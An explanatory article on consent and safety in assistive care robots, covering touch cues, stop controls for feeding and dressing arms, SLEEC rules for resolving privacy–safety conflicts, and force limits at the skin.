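In outside-mouth transfer, a feeding robot holds food in front of the diner, who gives consent by leaning in to take it. Someone who can't lean forward can't give consent this way. Someone who needs help washing her back can't either, because the robot has to make the contact.

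Asking during contact raises another problem, because the touch may affect the answer. In an experiment described in *The persuasive power of robot touch* (Hoffmann and Krämer, 2021), 48 students had a counselling conversation with a small humanoid robot that either did or didn't touch their hand. *A pat on the hand from a humanoid robot boosts positive feelings* (Ellwood, 2021) reports that the robot patted students in the touch group four times, once while asking whether they would consider taking a particular business course. These students were more likely to say they would, and none of them pulled their hand away.

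Saying that one would consider a course is a small commitment, and a pat from a cute robot is very different from being washed by one. People also vary in how they react to a robot's touch. *Propensity to trust shapes perceptions of comforting touch* cites evidence that it can be less pleasant than a person's. Still, a robot that asks to move on to someone's chest while holding her forearm could get a yes that she wouldn't otherwise have given. The robot should take the easy precaution of lifting its hand away, asking, and waiting for an answer before it touches her again.

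### Showing where the robot will touch

Speech is a clumsy way to indicate a body part. A robot that says "I am going to wipe your arm" leaves it unclear which arm it means and whether it will start at the wrist or the shoulder. In *Mirror Skin*, Wagmann, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose covering a robot with a display that works like a mirror. If the robot intends to touch someone's left forearm with its right hand, a live image of that forearm appears on the hand, with the target outlined. A small portrait of either the robot or the person shows who should make the contact. The person can wiggle her fingers and see them move in the image, which helps her tell whether it shows her left or right hand.

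The team tested the idea in virtual reality with 12 people aged 22 to 31. Each of them judged 72 planned touches as quickly as possible, saying which body parts would meet and who would start.

| What the robot used | Correct answers | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures and gaze | 82% | 5.1 seconds |
| Mirror image, robot still | 97% | 2.3 seconds |
| Mirror image, robot moving | 94% | 2.9 seconds |

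The gestures caused the most trouble when the robot was going to touch the person. Participants found it hard to distinguish neighbouring parts of the arm, such as the forearm and the upper arm. This matters in personal care because someone may have agreed to be touched on one and not the other. The image also appeared before the robot moved, which left more time to object.

The study took place in virtual reality, so no robot touched the participants and they didn't have to lie still and be washed. When the arm moved, the robot's body sometimes hid the image, and curved surfaces distorted it. The researchers explained the display to participants beforehand and didn't test it with older people or people with poor sight. A person whose head is tilted back for a hair wash couldn't see it at all. Showing someone a planned touch also isn't the same as asking her about it, so the robot would still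 have to wait for an answer or give her a quick way to refuse.

### Reading cues during a meal

Feeding robots commonly treat an open mouth as a request for food. Typically, the arm brings the food to a waiting point and the robot tells the diner to open their mouth when ready. Once the diner turns towards a camera and does so, the arm moves the rest of the way to the mouth. This signal is fairly clear when someone eats alone. At a shared table, people also open their mouths to talk, laugh and yawn, and a diner who has to face a camera before each bite must keep breaking off the conversation. Even a long, deliberate opening, like the one FEAST's home user chose, takes effort at every bite.

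The food also arrives some time after the signal. A person may open her mouth, then hear a question and start to answer while the fork is still coming. If the robot treats the open mouth as consent to the whole movement, it may keep bringing the fork when she is no longer ready.

*WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the diner's cues throughout most of the robot's approach. The diner wears a throat microphone and glasses with a motion sensor. These pick up head movements, chewing, swallowing and the diner's own speech. Twice a second, a small neural network uses the latest second of signals to predict the time until the next bite.

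The robot compares this prediction with a threshold that the user can set. The arm moves forward if the predicted time is no longer than the threshold and stops otherwise. A higher threshold therefore makes the robot more assertive.

The researchers trained the network on 14 people without motor impairments, who sat in a wheelchair with straps that restricted their movement. Six controlled the arm with a button, and the arm moved only while they held the button down. The other eight believed the robot was autonomous, but a researcher secretly worked the button and watched for chewing, talking and glances at the robot.

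The network's predictions were only modestly accurate. For people whose data it had not seen, its average error was 2.8 seconds, compared with 3.3 seconds for always guessing the average time. With a six-second threshold, its decisions to move or stop matched those of the six people who had controlled the arm themselves about 67% of the time. An arm that never moved would have matched them about 60% of the time. Padmanabha and colleagues point out that people often accept several different timings, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean a badly timed bite.

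Diners liked WAFFLE better than one would expect from these figures. Fifteen people without motor impairments compared it with the open-mouth signal and with a robot that offered food every 45 seconds, and 13 ranked WAFFLE first overall. All 15 found its timing appropriate when they ate alone, and 13 did when they ate while talking to a researcher. All 15 also found the open-mouth signal's timing appropriate when they ate alone, but only 11 did during conversation. WAFFLE still offered food at the wrong time to some people, and one complained that it was "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk".

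Two people with motor impairments then used the method at home with the FEAST arm, eating six bites alone and six in company. The man, who needed the robot to put food inside his mouth, chose the most cautious of five settings, while the woman, who took food from outside her mouth, chose the most assertive. People might reasonably want more caution when a utensil goes past their lips, but two people are too few to establish a pattern. Both gave the system the highest rating for feeling in control when they ate alone. The woman preferred it to caregivers who watched television while they fed her.

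In the earlier test, some people opened their mouths as the food came close, and the software treated this as a signal to stop. For these home meals, the researchers therefore made the arm finish its approach once it was within 5 cm of the mouth, whatever the sensors predicted. FEAST's other safety features still applied. The change probably made meals smoother, but the diner could no longer stop the arm in those last 5 cm by chewing, talking or moving her head. She has the most reason to want to stop it there, so a system like this needs another stop that works all the way to the lips.

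WAFFLE uses implicit control, in which a robot responds to a person's natural cues instead of explicit commands. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) presents guidelines for this approach, based on users' comments on WAFFLE and a second feeding system, CRAFTT. CRAFTT tracks the diner's face, gaze and head movements for signs of discomfort and adjusts how fast the arm approaches and how close it comes. Twenty-six people without motor impairments tried CRAFTT.

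Gupta and colleagues recommend implicit control for tasks that would otherwise require the same small decision repeatedly, and for close contact where comfort depends on how the robot moves. The cues should be obviously connected to the robot's response, as when the arm waits because the person is chewing. The robot should also adapt to the person without becoming unpredictable.

Their analysis shows that a method meant to save users effort can create work when the software misreads their cues. One WAFFLE user noticed that the robot sometimes missed their chewing, so they had to keep watching it. Some users felt that they had to stay "unnaturally still". A few preferred the open-mouth signal because it was explicit. The guidelines allow for combining implicit control with an explicit safety override, which should be compulsory for contact with the body.

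The guidelines are less helpful on consent, which requires that the person can actually stop the robot. They concern the feeling of control, which Gupta and colleagues define as the user's perception that their behaviour meaningfully influences the robot. Feeling in control makes a meal more pleasant, and one CRAFTT user said, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions". But the system adjusted the arm's speed and distance, so a diner who relied on a grimace to stop the fork might have found that it only slowed down.

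Gupta and colleagues also suggest that people who depend on caregivers may still feel in control of a somewhat unreliable robot. This may be true, but people with few alternatives often put up with things that others would refuse, so their tolerance is a poor reason to give them a less reliable robot.

### Stopping as withdrawal of consent

In personal care, a stop button lets people say no as well as protecting them from a faulty machine, which is the purpose engineers usually have in mind. People may press it when the robot is working perfectly, and they don't owe anyone a reason.

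In the robot-nurse experiment, an experimenter held the stop button, and in the walking study an experimenter controlled the robot. This is sensible in a laboratory, but it makes the participant's refusal depend on someone else noticing it and acting quickly. A care recipient at home needs her own stop control, placed where she can move most reliably, such as beside her head, under a foot or against her cheek. A caregiver should have one too. One of the disabled diners in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* wanted an aide to be able to correct the robot's mistakes, since an aide would know the person's history and wishes. But an aide who can stop the arm shouldn't be able to restart it after the care recipient has said no.

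A person's reach can change during a meal. Another diner said she could press buttons when she felt well but might need more help when she was tired or her hand was sore. A stop control that she can work easily at noon may be too hard for her to use by evening, so whoever sets up the robot should test it at the time of day when she is weakest, in the chair and position she will use.

The button that six of WAFFLE's training participants used let the arm move only while they held it down, so letting go stopped it. This means the robot also stops if the user faints, drops the button or loses interest. But the user has to keep pressing throughout every approach, which many care recipients can't do, and a muscle spasm could hold the button down when the user wants to let go. Handheld controls for factory robots address a similar problem with a three-position switch, which stops the machine if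 the operator either releases it or squeezes it hard. That could suit someone with a dependable grip, but someone without one would need another way to stop the robot.

Speech is a poor choice as the only stop signal for a feeding robot, because the diner will often have food or a fork in her mouth. Noise, fatigue or a cough can also make a spoken stop fail. Ruth's backup signal was to turn her head to the left. This works while the fork is in front of her lips, but turning her head with a fork between her teeth could hurt her. When the robot places food inside her mouth, she would need a signal that leaves her head still, such as a foot switch, a long blink or perhaps a hum that a throat microphone could detect. She should practise it with her mouth full. If the robot loses contact with the switch or sensor that carries her signal, it should stop.

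A pause is different from a withdrawal of consent. The WAFFLE arm waits while the user chews and moves again when the chewing ends. Most people want this, because chewing means "not yet". A person who presses stop may mean "no more", and a robot that resumes as soon as she is quiet has ignored her. After a deliberate stop, it should start again only when she gives a deliberate yes. Some cues are ambiguous. A diner who turns away may be listening to a friend or may have had enough, so the robot can wait at a distance and ask once. If she doesn't answer, it should stay where it is, even if some of the food gets cold.

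After a stop, the arm also has to move away from the person. Freezing is the simplest response, and many people expect it from a stop button, but it could leave a fork 3 cm from Ruth's lips after she has said no, and she may be unable to turn away. A sudden retreat could frighten her too, especially if the arm swings past her eyes. A reasonable default for an approaching fork is to halt, hold still for a moment, and then back away slowly along the same path until it is well clear of her face. If the fork is already in her mouth, the arm should stop pushing at once, yield to her movements, and draw the fork straight out when her teeth are clear of it.

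How a robot should stop depends on the task, whatever software halts the arm. A washcloth can lift off the skin. A razor should lift straight off, because sliding it sideways could cut. A robot that has pulled a sleeve halfway up someone's arm can't simply withdraw, because it would drag the sleeve and the arm with it. It should stop pulling, let the fabric go slack and call a caregiver. The care recipient should see how the robot stops before she agrees to the task, because she may hesitate to use a stop that leaves her trapped or frightened.

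A person who stops the robot halfway through a bath still needs care. She is wet, cold and undressed, and she may still have soap in her eyes. Someone has to be close enough to bring a towel and ask what she would like to happen next.

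## Deciding what the robot does when consent conflicts with safety or privacy

Suppose Ruth, the woman from the feeding example, also has a robot that helps her dress at home. She has told it she doesn't want strangers to see her undressed. One evening, with one arm in her nightdress, she slides off the bed onto the floor. The robot can call a support worker, who could look at her through its cameras. Ruth says something, but her speech is unclear by this time of day. If the robot calls, a stranger may see her half naked against her wishes, but if it doesn't, she may lie there all night with a broken hip.

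A human carer would cover her with a blanket and ask what hurts. A robot's designers have to work out the response in advance, and the most developed method uses SLEEC rules, which are machine-readable rules that state a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural requirement and its exceptions. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) explains the method using a dressing robot much like Ruth's. The robot mainly dresses the user but also monitors their well-being. It has cameras, voice recognition, a touch screen and a link to a remote support team, and it can open and close the curtains. The user wears a smart watch that detects falls.

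### From principles to rules

Lawyers, ethicists, engineers, carers and users are supposed to work through the method's five stages together. They first list the principles that matter for this robot in this setting. For a robot that helps with dressing, these include respecting the user's autonomy, protecting her privacy, and benefiting her without harming her. The group doesn't rank the principles, because their importance depends on the situation.

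Next, the group turns each principle into something the robot can act on and matches it to the robot's equipment. For example, consent stands in for autonomy, and the robot can obtain it through voice recognition. The first rules from this stage are simple. One has the robot open the curtains whenever the user asks, and another has it call support by video when the user is distressed and fully dressed. Townsend and colleagues also let the robot make voice-only calls, because the user might be undressed. This removes much of the conflict in Ruth's case, since a support worker can talk to her without seeing her.

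In the third stage, the group looks for ways each rule could cause harm. For example, opening the curtains while the user is undressed would expose her to people in the street. In the fourth stage, the group decides which principle matters more in that situation and writes an exception. Townsend and colleagues favoured privacy, so their robot refuses to open the curtains and explains why.

Finally, the group records the effects of the revised rule and checks it for new problems. The robot's refusal could badly upset the user, so Townsend and colleagues added a second exception under which the robot opens the curtains if she is highly distressed. The group repeats the last three stages until another round would add nothing useful.

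### Four rules for a dressing robot

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a language for writing these rules precisely. In its basic form, a rule requires the robot to do something when an event occurs, unless a condition holds. An event, such as a fall or a request, happens at a particular moment. Conditions depend on things the robot can check at any time, such as the room temperature. Rules can also set deadlines, and a later exception overrides an earlier one.

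| When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| Dressing starts and the user is underdressed | Finish within 2 minutes | The room is below 19 °C: finish within 90 seconds; unless it is below 17 °C: finish within 60 seconds |
| The user asks for the curtains to be opened | Open them within 60 seconds | She is underdressed: refuse within 30 seconds; unless her distress is above medium: open them within 60 seconds |
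| The user falls | Call support within 1 minute | She doesn't agree to support calls; unless it is an emergency |
| The user or robot abandons dressing | Agree to try again within 2 minutes, or else call support | She doesn't agree to support calls (this exception applies only to the call) |

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* that the order of the exceptions matters. If the order were reversed in the curtain rule, the robot would refuse to open the curtains for a woman who was both undressed and very distressed.

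Getir Yaman and colleagues intend their fall rule to make the robot get the user's agreement before calling support, except in an emergency. But in their language, an exception with no action of its own cancels the rule, so the rule, read literally, doesn't require the robot to call anyone in an emergency. Adding "then call support" after the last exception would fix this. The mistake is easy to miss because a person reading the rule would probably understand what it was meant to say.

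### Finding contradictions and gaps

Software can search a set of rules for four kinds of fault:

- **Contradiction:** in some situation, the robot can't obey two of the rules at once.
- **Redundancy:** one rule adds nothing to another. "Finish dressing" is redundant beside "finish dressing within two minutes".
- **Insufficiency:** the rules allow something that they ought to prevent.
- **Over-restriction:** the rules prevent something that the robot is supposed to do.

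*Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates a tool that checks pairs of rules for contradictions. In one example, the first rule requires the robot to open the curtains within three seconds of a request, and the second forbids opening them while the user is undressed. The tool combines the two rules and checks for a point where the robot has no permitted next step. It finds one three seconds after an undressed user's request, when the robot can neither wait any longer nor open the curtains. The tool found four contradictory pairs in a set of nine dressing rules.

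Another tool, *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), examines all the rules together and can also find insufficient or overly restrictive ones. People first have to specify which harms the rules should prevent and which functions they should preserve, so it won't find a gap that nobody thought to check for.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) works through a contradiction in the rules for ALMI, a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One rule requires the robot to call emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but if the person doesn't agree, it must not call for four minutes.

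Suppose a man falls at noon and tells the robot not to call anyone, and the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01. The robot must call by 12:03, but it isn't allowed to call until 12:04. Calinescu and colleagues resolve the contradiction by shortening the ban on calling to one minute, so that it ends at 12:01 and the robot has two minutes to call.

The rule about falls was also over-restrictive. An unconscious man can't agree, so the robot would treat his silence as a refusal and leave him on the floor. In the repaired rule, the ban applies only if the person is responsive and doesn't agree. The robot therefore needs a new ability to check whether someone is responsive, such as by asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the person answers. This repair is clearly right, because a robot should wait if someone doesn't answer its request to touch her, but call for help if she doesn't answer after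 a fall.

Shortening the ban is a worse fix, because it also weakens the man's refusal. After one minute, the rule no longer stops the robot from calling an ambulance that he has clearly refused. An exception for smoke alarms would have removed the contradiction and kept the full four minutes. But even four minutes is short for a firm refusal. The language requires every ban to have a time limit, so that a rule can't permanently disable one of the robot's functions. Some of the experts who wrote rules for Getir Yaman and colleagues had to change them because of this requirement. A refusal should last until the person changes their mind or their condition changes, which is hard to express as a number of minutes.

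### Checking a design against the rules

Even when the rules are consistent, a robot's software may break them. To check this, engineers model the software as a diagram of states, such as "idle" and "dressing", and the events that move it between them. A program called a model checker then searches for a sequence of events that breaks a rule. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the robot was fetching ingredients when its user fell. The robot took three minutes to abandon that task and another two to call for help, which broke the four-minute limit. The checker lists the events in order, so engineers can see what caused the delay.

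For the dressing robot, Getir Yaman and colleagues recruited five experts from psychology, law, ethics and engineering. The experts' rules, plus seven the researchers added, made a set of 21. The pairwise tool found three contradictions and six redundancies, and the experts reduced the set to 16. The contradictions arose because experts had written the same rule using different names for the robot's functions. The tool was therefore useful for finding inconsistent vocabulary, but this test gives little evidence of how well it handles real moral disagreement.

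The design satisfied four of the five remaining rules that applied to it. It broke the rule about abandoned dressing, which gives the user two minutes to agree to try again before the robot calls support. The design required a call within one minute of a fall, so the two requirements conflicted when a user fell and dressing was abandoned. An expert agreed that the one-minute limit was too strict and that the engineers should relax it. That choice is questionable because it could delay help for a user who has fallen, and the fall rule also sets a one-minute deadline. Dropping the two-minute wait after a fall would be safer.

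Even the rules that the design satisfied give limited reassurance. The model marks dressing as complete whether or not it succeeded, so the robot could meet its deadline with Ruth's arm still stuck in a sleeve. The robot also opens the curtains after a fall, which could leave a half-dressed woman on the floor in view of her neighbours. This doesn't break the curtain rule, because that rule applies only when the user asks. *LEGOS-SLEEC* could find this gap if somebody listed open curtains while the user is undressed as a harm to prevent.

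### Putting the rules into a working robot

*The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) uses a dressing robot to teach engineers the whole process, from writing the rules to verifying a design. Two other papers deal with what happens once the robot is running. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) turns each exception into an alternative behaviour for the robot, and the software switches between behaviours as conditions change. Its version of the curtain rule adds a warning before the robot opens the curtains for a distressed, undressed user. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) lets people add or remove rules as requirements change, although its demonstration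 uses firefighting drones.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) presents nine rules for a humanoid robot that supports patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. It leaves severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary programming. That way, an emergency response doesn't depend on the ethics software working. But a fall can be an emergency and also raise a question of consent, so the lawyers and ethicists who review the rules should review that programming too.

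Calinescu and colleagues also argue that developers should cancel a robot if they can't agree on its rules or make it comply with them, and they count this as a good outcome. This principle is useful in personal care, where a team that has spent years on a bathing robot may be tempted to keep adding exceptions to the rules.

### Who writes the rules

Townsend and colleagues want users and carers to help write the rules, but the published examples rely heavily on academic and technical experts. The five specialisms listed for the dressing robot did not include nursing or care work. *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*, in the Normative Requirements Repository, lists four rule writers, with backgrounds in computer science, engineering, psychology and law. Potential users and their carers helped choose ALMI's tasks, but that is different from deciding when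 it may override them.

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) suggest that rule writers imagine they don't know what position they will occupy and might turn out to be the person affected. This idea, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls, might discourage rules that mainly suit the care provider. However, a healthy lawyer who imagines lying half dressed on the floor may badly misjudge what Ruth would mind most, and someone could ask her instead.

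The same paper considers a user who refuses medicine. If the medicine isn't critical, the robot accepts the refusal but tells a human supervisor after a set number of refusals. The decision is harder when the medicine is critical, because an adult with capacity may refuse that too. The robot should then call a person, and it certainly shouldn't give the medicine by force.

Some exceptions also depend on guesses about where people live. One of Townsend and colleagues' rules tells the robot to close the curtains before dressing someone, unless they are on the third floor or above. The exception makes sense beside an open field but not opposite another block of flats. The rule writers accept that they can't foresee every exception and present the method as a way to keep adding them. This is a fair reply for curtains but less comforting for falls, where discovering a missing exception may mean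 that someone has been badly hurt.

### When sensors misread distress

The curtain rule depends on whether the user is highly distressed, which a robot might infer from her heart rate, face and voice. All three can be misleading, because the effort of dressing can raise her heart rate, Parkinson's disease can make her face less expressive, and multiple sclerosis can change her speech. The robot may leave her visible from the street if it wrongly decides that she is very upset, and it will keep refusing her request if it misses real distress. Model checking can't catch either mistake, because it is done on the assumption that the robot's reading is correct.

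Even with perfect sensors, the rule would be strange, because the robot would refuse a woman who calmly asked for her curtains to be opened but obey her if she became upset enough. The privacy is her own, so she can give it up. The robot should ask, "You're undressed. Shall I open them anyway?" and do as she says. Her privacy and autonomy conflict only if she hasn't realised that people can see in, or if she lacks the capacity to decide.

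### Whether a rule can capture empathy

Townsend and colleagues think that the people who design and program the robot need empathy, and that the rules record what those people think a considerate carer would do. They don't claim that the robot has empathy or expect to build it in. This answers the objection that a machine can't care about anyone, but the rules can still be poor substitutes for a carer's judgement.

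The rule that speeds up dressing in a cold room is one example. It is labelled empathetic because nobody wants to sit undressed at 16 °C, but hurrying could hurt a user with a stiff shoulder, who may need longer than 60 seconds. A considerate carer would turn up the heating before starting and put a blanket round her. The design already lets the robot control the room temperature, so a better rule would have it warm the room first.

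### Privacy and control in the bath

People also disagree about what counts as considerate care. Robohub's *Balance of privacy and control key to acceptance of robot bath assistants* (2014) reports a poll that asked readers how much autonomy they would accept in a bathing robot. Almost half preferred a fully autonomous robot with no human supervision. Another 39% were comfortable giving the robot partial control, 13% wanted full autonomy with human supervision, and 4% wanted no autonomy.

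Most people who chose full autonomy wanted privacy because they would feel uncomfortable bathing in front of a human caregiver. People who preferred partial control often doubted that a fully autonomous robot would be safe, and some wanted to adjust the bath to their own comfort. A few worried about their privacy from the robot itself. Robohub doesn't report how many people answered, and readers of a robotics website are probably keener on robots than most people who need help with bathing. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about care recipients. The reasons are still plausible, but they support conflicting designs. For example, having a supervisor watch by camera would reassure some people but make others uncomfortable.

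A single rule about supervision would therefore suit some users badly, however carefully experts wrote it. The rule language can already accommodate some of these differences, because it lets the installer set values for each user when installing the robot. The installer could ask a bather whether a supervisor should watch, only listen, or wait outside the door until called, and should explain the different risks of each choice. For example, a supervisor who only listens might not notice that someone has quietly slipped under the water.

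Ruth could make similar choices before the robot first dresses her. She might ask it to call her sister before the support team, and to keep the camera off while she can answer. If she falls and doesn't reply within 30 seconds, it may call the support team and turn the camera on, but it should keep the curtains closed.

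## Limiting force and motion at the skin

Even when a person has agreed to be touched, the robot must touch her gently, including when she moves suddenly or its camera-based estimate of her position is wrong. Engineers combine several protections. With a force threshold, the robot stops or changes its motion when the measured force exceeds a set limit. Compliant control is software that makes the arm give way when pushed, and soft tools give way by themselves. Moving slowly leaves more time to react, and a supervising program can stop the arm when a sensor or another program fails.

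### Force thresholds and the half-second stop

Nanavati and colleagues set their feeding arm to abandon a movement if it measures more than 1 newton of force while approaching the face, or more than 4 newtons during most other movements. When the arm picks up food, the limit can be as high as 50 newtons, because a fork may need a hard push to pierce firm food and the plate is well away from the user's face. The software has to lower that limit before the arm approaches the mouth. Otherwise, the fork could press very hard on the user's lips before the arm stopped.

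The person can also feel more force than the threshold, because the arm keeps moving for a moment after the sensor detects contact. If the contact behaves like a spring, the peak force is roughly:

peak force = threshold + (stiffness × speed × stopping time)

Suppose a fork moving at 140 mm per second takes 0.02 seconds to stop, so it travels another 2.8 mm. If the contact has a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre, a 1-newton threshold allows a peak of 3.8 newtons. Slowing the fork to 35 mm per second would reduce the peak to 1.7 newtons. A soft tool with a tenth of the stiffness would reduce it to about 1.3 newtons, even at full speed. These numbers are invented, but they show why a low threshold works best with slow movement and a soft tool.

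The feeding arm's watchdog program runs 60 times a second. It checks, among other things, that the force sensor and emergency stop are connected and that nobody has pressed the stop. If every check passes, it sends an all-clear signal. The arm stops if it receives no all-clear for 0.5 seconds, or about 30 checks in a row, so it keeps moving when a single message is lost but stops if the watchdog crashes.

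In half a second, a robot's fork could travel farther than the 5 cm that some feeding robots leave between their stopping point and the mouth. If one joint turns at 0.2 radians per second and the fork is 0.7 metres from that joint, the fork moves at 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 metres per second. It then covers 7 cm in half a second, plus its braking distance. The joint speed and fork distance are assumptions, not measurements from the Washington robot.

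The force threshold should still catch most contacts during that half second, but this robot's force sensor sends its readings through a battery-powered wireless transmitter. If the transmitter fails, the arm may be unable to detect contact until the watchdog times out. The arm would probably still be following its planned path, so the danger would be greatest for someone who had just leaned forward or whose face the camera had located wrongly. Users can set how fast the arm moves near their mouth, and at a quarter of the assumed speed the fork would travel less than 2 cm. A shorter time limit would also help but would cause more unnecessary stops on a slow network.

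The software also confines the arm to a tight imaginary box and rejects any plan that would turn a joint too far. These limits should prevent wide swings near the user, but during the home trial they sometimes left the arm with no permitted route to the food.

The Washington arm stops when it meets too much force, but it doesn't yield, and Nanavati and colleagues suggest compliant control as an improvement. The simplest compliant arm pulls towards its target with a force proportional to how far it is from the target. If the arm's stiffness is 200 newtons per metre, a person who pushes the fork 2 cm off course feels it push back with 4 newtons. Halving the stiffness halves that force, but it also makes the arm less accurate and less able to pull a sleeve over an elbow.

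### Dressing an arm that the camera can't see

When a robot dresses someone, the sleeve hides the arm from the camera just when the robot needs to track it. If the wearer bends her elbow slightly, the camera image may hardly change, but the sleeve can catch on the elbow and the robot may keep pulling.

Earlier systems avoided this problem by having people keep still. *One Policy to Dress Them All*, a 2023 study with 17 people and 510 trials, captured the arm's shape before dressing began and used it throughout. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, added force sensing and ran 240 trials with 10 people. Their software used vision to propose movements, predicted how much force each would cause, and avoided those that would pull too hard.

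Predicting force is much harder when the arm moves. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, compared dressing methods in a simulation with moving arms. A robot that used only vision pulled the sleeve over 36% of the upper arm on average. Filtering out movements with a high predicted force raised this to 37%, while their own method reached 64%. A robot can also keep the force low by making no progress, so low force is a poor goal by itself.

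Hao and colleagues instead let the measured force change how the robot interprets what it sees. Their neural network turns the camera's view of the arm, sleeve and gripper into a set of numerical features, from which it chooses the next movement. Each feature is adjusted using the measured force:

new feature = (scale × old feature) + shift

The network calculates the scale and shift from the force reading, so the same view can lead to different movements depending on whether the sleeve is sliding freely or pulling hard.

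The robot first learned from simulated arms that stayed still, because simulators handle cloth on a moving person badly. It then dressed eight people in 192 real trials while they moved their arms, and the researchers used the recordings to retrain it. The training rewarded progress in pulling the sleeve on and penalised force. The penalty rose with the square of the force up to 8 newtons and then stayed constant. Pulling harder than that added no penalty, so the robot needed a separate safety limit. In the final study, a trial ended if the force exceeded 18 newtons.

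That study had 264 trials with 12 people aged 21 to 39, and 168 of the trials used the new method. The two garments had long, narrow sleeves that didn't stretch. Participants waved, scratched their heads, used a phone or moved as they liked, to simulate tremors, spasms and changes of posture. With the new method, the sleeve covered an average of 85% of the whole arm and 74% of the upper arm. Participants generally agreed that the new method used appropriate force and was comfortable, and they rated it above both older methods on these points.

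The robot did much worse when people lowered their arms, covering only 60% of the whole arm and 40% of the upper arm. The sleeve then hid almost the entire arm, and some participants pulled the garment and gripper down with considerable force. In one failure, the sleeve caught beneath the elbow. The poor performance with lowered arms matters because someone with weak shoulders may be unable to keep her arm up for long. The robot also needed the arm to start within reach and the garment to be in its gripper already.

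Each step took about a second, so the robot could easily miss a spasm while working out its next movement. A faster compliant controller ran at a lower level to keep contact safe in the meantime. Other dressing robots will need something similar while their vision software is this slow.

### Asking the wearer about a snag

*Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a dressing controller that asks the wearer for help when the force is high. To set the thresholds, the team measured the forces an occupational therapist used when pulling a sleeve onto seven healthy people, who held their arms in postures common after a stroke. The controller treats forces up to 15 newtons as normal, those from 15 to 35 newtons as a possible snag, and anything higher as hazardous.

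When the force exceeds 35 newtons, the robot pauses, relaxes its arm and asks through a text chatbot whether the wearer can free the garment. If she can, she adjusts it and tells the robot to continue. Otherwise, she can end the task or have the robot try to free the garment. The robot does this by backing up and changing its path, and it gives up if the snag lasts more than 40 seconds.

The wearer can also report pain, and the robot then pauses and offers to continue more gently or stop. Each request for gentler handling lowers its speed. If she asks again at the lowest speed, the robot aborts the task and says it will call for assistance.

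| Test | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wearer helps with snags | 12 | 25 of 31 serious snags resolved; the wearer ended the task in the other 6 |
| Robot tries alone | 9 | 20 of 23 serious snags resolved; 3 ran out of time |
| Wearer reports pain | 3 | 1 completed, 2 aborted |
| No force monitoring or response to pain | 3 | Forces reached 40 to 60 newtons; the wearer pressed the emergency stop each time |

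Two healthy people from the research group did all the testing, and the team created the snags deliberately. The results suggest that the sequence works as designed, but they don't show whether it suits a care recipient. She may be unable to free a sleeve or type a message with one arm caught in it, although the team plans to add speech. Slowing down may not relieve her pain either, because if the robot is pulling a stiff shoulder in the wrong direction, going slower only prolongs the pull. The robot should ask where it hurts and let the fabric go slack before offering to continue.

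The robot could also ask about snags sooner. In one logged trial, the force passed 15 newtons about 7.6 seconds before it passed 35. Asking at 15 newtons would interrupt dressing more often, but the robot could at least slow down then.

Hao and colleagues ended a trial at 18 newtons, about half the force at which Rafiq and colleagues' controller pauses. Neither limit has been established as safe for a frail person's arm, and Rafiq's team expects to adjust its limit for older people and people who have had strokes.

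### Telling a bite from a spasm

Placing food inside the mouth needs even finer control, because people normally push on the utensil as they eat. *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (Shaikewitz, Wu and colleagues, 2022) divides the movement into two phases. As the fork enters, the robot yields easily in every direction so the person can guide it. When the robot detects an upward or downward force of more than 0.3 newtons, it treats this as a bite and resists more firmly along the line out of the mouth so that the food comes off the fork, while still yielding sideways. If it detects no bite within 1.5 seconds, it withdraws, so the person can refuse the food by not biting. A force above 3 newtons stops the arm.

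Eleven able-bodied people compared this two-phase method with a fork that always yielded more and one that always yielded less. The most yielding fork delivered the food in 59 of 66 attempts, compared with 62 for the two-phase method and 63 for the least yielding fork. The most yielding fork also ranked worst for safety and comfort. Its movements were jerky, and it moved away when people tried to pull the food off.

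This robot located the mouth only once and relied on the person keeping still for about ten seconds. It also could not tell whether a push of more than 0.3 newtons came from a bite, the tongue or a spasm. Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *Feel the Bite*. They mounted one camera above the utensil and another below it, because a utensil near the mouth blocks much of a single camera's view. In tests on images with an artificial utensil added, their method located points around the mouth with an error of about 3.7 mm, compared with at least 83 mm for two earlier feeding systems. The arm can therefore follow a moving head, pause when the mouth closes and back away from a sudden forward spasm.

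Once the utensil touches the person, the software uses a tenth of a second of force readings and facial movements to sort the contact into one of four types, which require different responses.

| Contact | Typical cause | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | The utensil brushes the mouth on the way in | Continue towards its target |
| Tongue push | The person moves the food to where she can bite it | Yield, and remember the position |
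| Spasm | Her head or jaw moves involuntarily | Yield until the movement ends, then continue |
| Bite | She takes the food | Withdraw the utensil |

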